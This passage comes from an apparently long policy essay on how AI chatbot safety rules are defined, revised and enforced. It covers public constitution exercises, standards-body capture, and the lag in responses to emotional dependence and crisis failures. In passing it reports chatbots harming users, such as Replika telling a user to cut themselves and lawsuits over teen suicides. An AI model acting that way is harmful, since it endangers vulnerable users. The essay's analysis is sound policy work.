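The participants did not choose the 0.723 cut-off either. The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They matched the number in Anthropic's own constitution mainly to make training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare.

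About half the concepts in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who used both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model had lower bias scores in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark, but that is weak evidence of less prejudice because BBQ seems to measure reasoning. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

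OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to each of several contentious prompts, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI staff decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt.

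In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent. An automated method for turning participants' views into rules missed this. A company that automates such consultations to hear from more people could therefore miss the kind of detail that matters most in the teenager's case.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later turned the same participants' views into about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Many of the criteria conflict. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The criteria show people's reasons, but they are a poor guide to what any one person will accept.

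Participants in these exercises were not asked how many failures they would tolerate. Voting on principles cannot settle that question, because almost everyone would agree that a chatbot should never encourage suicide, even though no company can guarantee that it never will. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged matters such as erotica without weighing them against children's safety.

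The public could answer a more concrete question. The detector in the earlier example catches 99% of the 1,500 people at risk among a million users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If engineers adjusted it to catch 95% and wrongly flag only 0.2%, it would miss 60 more people at risk and spare about 8,000 others an unnecessary crisis message. The question would be whether reaching one more person at risk is worth sending about 133 unnecessary messages.

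A citizens' assembly, whose members hear evidence and discuss it before deciding, would suit this question better than a quick online vote. It could also include fifteen-year-olds, who can't vote in elections. But an assembly has no authority of its own, so a legislature would have to set it up and commit to acting on the result. A company running the assembly could choose what it discussed and ignore its decision.

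### Remedies and their weaknesses

Balanced voting limits how many votes any one interest can hold, so companies cannot pass a text by themselves. This depends on classifying members correctly. Suppose industry may hold no more than 30 of a committee's 90 votes. If 12 consultants who advise AI companies register as independents, the industry can probably count on 42 votes. The European Commission's two conflicting accounts of JTC 21's membership suggest that classifying members is a problem in practice. A balanced vote may also come too late, after a few regular participants have settled most of the text.

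Paying civil society groups to take part gives them the time and expertise that companies already have. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the period before the first draft was potentially the most important, so the money would need to arrive early. The groups that the EU funds still cannot vote, so money alone is not enough. A group may also hesitate to criticise a funder it relies on. Groups can also misjudge the people they speak for, as a children's charity might with teenagers.

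Funding disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust a benchmark or an expert. With it, readers would have known from the start that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and it does little about influence that involves no payment, such as officials' admiration for engineers. Most of the experts Wei interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, and one had attended dinners that pushed the limits on gifts as far as possible.

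Conflict-of-interest rules keep people with a stake out of the decision, or make them wait before taking a job with a company they have overseen. These rules can also exclude the people who know most. According to Wei and colleagues, government ethics offices often lack the knowledge of the AI industry needed to judge which jobs create a conflict. A narrower rule would let company engineers give evidence and help design the tests but not vote on the acceptable failure rate.

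*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board that would write the methods auditors use and keep revising them, much as the board that sets American accounting standards gives guidance when new questions arise. Auditors would examine a company's whole development process and its attitude to safety as well as the finished model. They would report failures even if the company fixed them before release, and any confidentiality agreement they signed would be public.

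The proposal would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient standard, as SB 813 may allow. Manheim and colleagues want audits to establish facts, such as whether a chatbot can be misused in a certain way. They would leave it to regulators and lawmakers, not the board, to set requirements for what is safe enough. They also warn that a numerical limit can become a target, because a company that finds safety expensive will get as close to the limit as it can. That is a real drawback, but a company that moves from 5% unsafe replies to just under a 1% limit has still made its product much safer.

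Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that a board would not by itself solve capture. They imagine its members as people who build and carry out audits, with cooperation from regulators and industry. Those people may depend on AI companies for income, as TÜV Rheinland depended on clients such as PIP. The board would therefore need rules on votes, funding and conflicts of interest, and seats for people who neither sell nor buy audits.

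## How fast can each definition change, and is faster better?

Each member added to a committee is another person who can object, so a more representative body will often be slower. How much that matters depends on how slow the existing sources of definitions already are, which the history of one hazard roughly shows.

### One hazard, from the first reports to the law

The hazard is that a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot that fails to respond properly in a crisis. Adam Raine's parents, who are suing OpenAI, say ChatGPT became their son's "closest confidant" before he died (Nolan, 2025).

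In March 2016, Miner (2016) published tests of how Siri and other phone assistants responded to users in crisis. The assistants often failed to recognise a problem or refer the user to help, according to UCSF's *'Hey Siri, I’m Depressed'* (2016). But Siri already gave a helpline number to anyone who said they wanted to commit suicide, so at least one company had acted before the study came out.

Evidence of dependence took longer to appear. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, studied 582 Reddit posts about mental health and the companion app Replika, written between June 2017 and April 2021. Negative experiences came up in 218 posts and positive ones in 144. Some users felt that Replika had needs and that they had to look after it, which is unusual in other kinds of technology dependence. Scientific American describes one user who asked whether to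 cut themselves with a razor, and Replika answered yes. These posts came from people who chose to write about their mental health, so they show that the harm existed but not how common it was.

Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, and the news site AlgeriaTech reports that the case was settled in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported that families had filed six such suits by mid-October 2025.

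| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | Researchers publish tests of phone assistants' crisis responses |
| December 2022 | Laestadius and colleagues publish their study of dependence |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI |
| December 2024 | MLCommons launches AILuminate, which covers suicide but not dependence |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, in force from 1 January 2026 |
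| October 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard tests |
| November 2025 | The APA publishes its advisory; Character.AI ends open-ended chats for teenagers |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, a general quality management standard |
| August 2026 | *Nature Medicine* publishes an audit method that covers insecure attachment |
| 10 September 2026 | California's governor signs SB 1119, with most duties starting on 1 July 2027 |
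| 28 October 2026 | New York's governor signs a chatbot law for minors, in force from 1 January 2027 |

None of the AI Act standards in progress is about dependence or crisis conversations. The draft of EN 18286 recognised psychological harm, but only in general terms.

### How far each source lagged

Companies release models much faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. The gaps between releases ranged from about one to five months, so three months is a reasonable round figure.

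The next table counts from December 2022, when Laestadius and colleagues published their study, to each source's response to dependence.

| Source | Response | Lag in months | Lag in release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company (OpenAI) | Standard tests, October 2025 | 34 | 11 |
| Clinical society (APA) | Advisory, November 2025 | 35 | 12 |
| Academic researchers | Audit method in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026 | 44 | 15 |
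| Legislature (California) | SB 1119 signed, September 2026 | 45 | 15 |
| Industry consortium (MLCommons) | Not among AILuminate's twelve hazards | More than 47 | More than 15 |
| Formal standards body (JTC 21) | No standard on the subject | More than 47 | More than 15 |

OpenAI came first, but only a month ahead of psychologists who had no access to its records. MLCommons's result is more surprising, since speed is supposed to be the consortium's main advantage. It can add a language in two months, but its working group has to decide that a harm belongs on the list before it can test for that harm.

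The lags depend heavily on the starting date. OpenAI's new tests and SB 243 each followed Garcia's lawsuit by about a year, and the APA's advisory followed it by about 13 months. For crisis failures, California's lag would be nine and a half years if counted from the 2016 study. That would be harsh on California, because assistants in 2016 mostly handled short commands rather than months of conversation.

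The table also covers only one hazard. It involved the deaths of children, which attracted reporters and lawyers, and responses to a less visible harm might have taken much longer. The academic row gives one example, which may not be the first test of its kind, and an earlier version of that work was already public. The responses differ in kind, since an advisory is easier to produce than a statute, and JTC 21 was working on subjects the European Commission had chosen. The sources also influenced one another, so the table can't show how long any of them would have taken alone.

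Revising a definition can be much quicker than writing the first one. OpenAI has issued 14 dated versions of its usage policies, about one every five months. California's legislature replaced SB 243's provisions on minors with stricter ones 11 months after the governor signed them, less time than an ISO committee normally takes to write a standard.

### Noticing, agreeing and making it bind

People who complain that rules are slow may mean the time it takes to notice a harm, to agree on a rule, or to make the rule binding. For dependence in California, these delays differed greatly in length.

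| Delay | Start and end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Earliest posts in the Replika sample to the published study | Up to 66 |
| Agreeing | Published study to the signing of SB 1119 | 45 |
| Making it bind | Signing to the start of most duties | 10 |

The first figure is a maximum because the earliest posts may not have been about dependence. Even so, a legislature that voted instantly could have shortened the ten years by less than half. Laestadius and colleagues collected their posts in April 2021 and published 20 months later. Replika's maker could have looked for the same pattern in its own records at any time, so giving researchers access to such records might save more time than a quicker vote.

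Definitions are delayed at different stages depending on who writes them. A company can agree on a rule and apply it almost at once. A clinical society can agree quickly, but its advice isn't binding unless someone else adopts it. A European standard also has to wait for citation in the Official Journal, which took three months for EN 18286. In *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE blamed the Commission's procedures since 2016 for "critical bottlenecks" in developing and citing standards.

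Legislators can shorten the delay between signing and enforcement by choosing an early start date. New York allowed 65 days, which LaCasse called a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California allowed 80 days for SB 243 and 294 for most of SB 1119, whose first audits are not due until 2029.

An older, broader law may already apply while a new one is pending. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* suggests that other states could adapt Kentucky's arguments to their existing consumer protection and privacy laws. Their attorneys general would not have to wait for a chatbot statute, but they would have to persuade a court that the older laws cover chatbots.

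### Keeping the rule and changing the detail

Legislators can also plan for change by putting a broad duty in the law and leaving the technical detail to a document that is easier to revise. EU product law works this way. Leibrock (2002), writing for the European Commission, explained that when a standards body revises a harmonised standard, the Commission only has to publish the new reference, without changing the law.

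American chatbot laws have begun to do something similar with clinical knowledge. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Oregon's law also requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding what the chatbot does if the user keeps expressing them, and Hawaii's requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts.

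Such wording can stay current for decades, but a company can't tell from it which practice is best. Clinicians, for example, disagree about whether a chatbot should question a suicidal user or hand them over immediately. Leibrock likewise criticised laws that refer only to the "state of the art" because a manufacturer cannot be certain which standard that means.

A law can be more definite by naming a particular document, either in a specific edition (a dated reference) or in whichever edition is current (an undated reference). Suppose a law required chatbots to pass "the 2026 edition" of a suicide-risk test. If researchers lengthened the test conversations from 30 turns to 400 in 2028, companies could keep using the short version. If the law named only the test, any new edition would apply as soon as it came out, whether it was the longer version or one that was much easier to pass.

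In building products, a dated reference can keep old editions in force after they have been revised. Glass for Europe, a trade association, gives the example of a 2005 European glass standard that refers to 1998 editions of six supporting documents. Standards bodies revised all six in 2011, but the new editions did not apply because nobody had updated and cited the main standard. Market authorities could not ask for test reports based on them. GNB's *Dated and undated references in HTS* (2026), which guides the organisations that assess construction products, confirms the general rule that assessors apply the cited edition if the reference is dated and the current one if it isn't.

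Scheduled reviews ensure that someone re-examines a rule even when no scandal has drawn attention to it. The European standards organisations' statutes provide for revision at least every five years, according to Leibrock. If a new model came out every three months, there would be about 20 releases in five years, so a chatbot test would need a much shorter review cycle.

An expiry clause goes further, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. California could have set its one-hour session limit to expire after three years and collected evidence in the meantime on whether teenagers were better off. An expiry date would suit a number chosen without much evidence, but it would be risky for a basic protection such as the crisis protocol, since opponents could remove it by blocking the renewal vote.

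Tests need version numbers as well. If a chatbot fails 2% of conversations in one version of a test and 5% in the next, the chatbot may be worse or the test may be harder. Testers can find out which by running the same chatbot through both versions before they retire the old one. They need new versions regularly, because leading models eventually pass nearly every item in an old test. Regulators could also approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does through its change control plans.

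### Why the law doesn't update itself

An undated reference may make it easier for a regulation to keep up with chatbots, but it also lets a private body change the law. If a regulation named an MLCommons benchmark without a date and MLCommons later revised it, companies would have new legal duties that no official had approved.

US federal agencies generally cannot write such references. When an agency makes an outside document part of a regulation, the approval covers one edition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) specifies that "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included". Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, gives several reasons:

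- People need to know what the law requires at any given time.
- The agency has to judge each edition for itself, because a good first edition does not guarantee a good second one.
- Federal law normally gives the public a chance to comment before a regulation changes.
- The Constitution limits how far Congress and agencies can hand their powers to others, especially to private organisations.

A private body can still do much of the drafting. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to reject a claim that the Federal Communications Commission had given its power to a private company that helps run a telecommunications fund (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, 2025). According to SCOTUSblog, the commission, not the company, approved the final figures. By the same reasoning, a federal agency could probably ask a consortium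 to draft each new version of a chatbot test, as long as officials made a real decision about whether to adopt it.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, has recommended ways to speed up that decision. Agency staff can take part in the private committee's work so they know what changes to expect. The agency can announce that it will accept a newer edition that is at least as protective as the old one. It can also use a shorter procedure for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The conference also proposed that Congress let outsiders petition for an update. The agency could adopt the update after taking public comment and finding that it served the regulation's purpose.

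These limits apply to federal agencies, and state law may allow more. SB 1119 defines disordered eating by widely adopted clinical standards, so the definition can change with medical opinion.

The EU reaches a similar result through the citation of standards, which the European Commission can refuse, restrict or withdraw under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012). A committee could get around this control if its standard referred to a second document without a date and the committee then revised that document. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN Annex ZA* (2024), a set of training slides for people who write standards, therefore tells them to date the references on which legal compliance depends, unless the case is exceptional and they give a very detailed justification.

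### The case for slow rules

Slowness has some value. A committee that takes two years to reach consensus may hear from a children's charity that would have missed a two-month consultation. Its members are also more likely to follow a rule they have had time to argue about. JTC 21's fast track saves months but gives up some of these benefits.

Companies and auditors need advance notice of a new rule, and they need it to last long enough to be worth preparing for. An auditor might spend six months training staff to run a test of long conversations. If the test changed every three months to match new models, the training would be out of date before the first audit. Frequent changes would hurt small companies most, because large ones can afford staff to track the changes full-time.

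Haste can also produce poor rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) criticized the EU for combining an urgent delay to the AI Act with lasting changes to its content, which it said forced legislators to choose "urgency over quality". DIGITALEUROPE's members benefit from delay, but the point about deadlines is sound and also applies to expiry clauses. California legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of their 2026 session, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

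Rules written soon after a scandal tend to address that scandal. Since 2025, legislators in 49 states and Washington, D.C., have proposed 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* attributes these bills partly to lawsuits over children's deaths. All 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed deal with suicidal users, but protections against emotional dependence are mostly for minors, even though adults can also become dependent on a chatbot.

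A more general objection is that legislators should wait until they know what the harms are. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) cites Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, which argued that rules written in advance are likely to miss the real harms or cost more than they are worth, and that untested guardrails are "more likely to raise uncertainty than lower it". This is a weak reason to delay rules on failures to respond properly to users in crisis, since researchers documented those failures in 2016. The argument is stronger for dependence, because nobody yet knows whether measures such as a one-hour limit reduce it.

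Slow procedures also make it harder to loosen a rule without anyone noticing. Suppose a regulator lets a consortium set the acceptable failure rate, and the consortium raises it from 1% to 3% in a technical update. Over a million conversations with suicidal users, that would permit 20,000 more failures. If the consortium had to publish the change and invite comments, parents would have a chance to object.

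But a slow procedure makes a weak rule as hard to change as a strong one, and users are exposed to the weak rule's failures while they wait. The best pace therefore depends on what is changing. Testers could add new prompts or longer conversations every few months without asking the public to reconsider how much harm it accepts. A change to the permitted failure rate should go through a slower process, with published reasons and time for people outside the industry to respond. If a chatbot turned out to be giving suicidal teenagers dangerous instructions, a regulator could order a temporary fix within days and hold the full debate before making it permanent.
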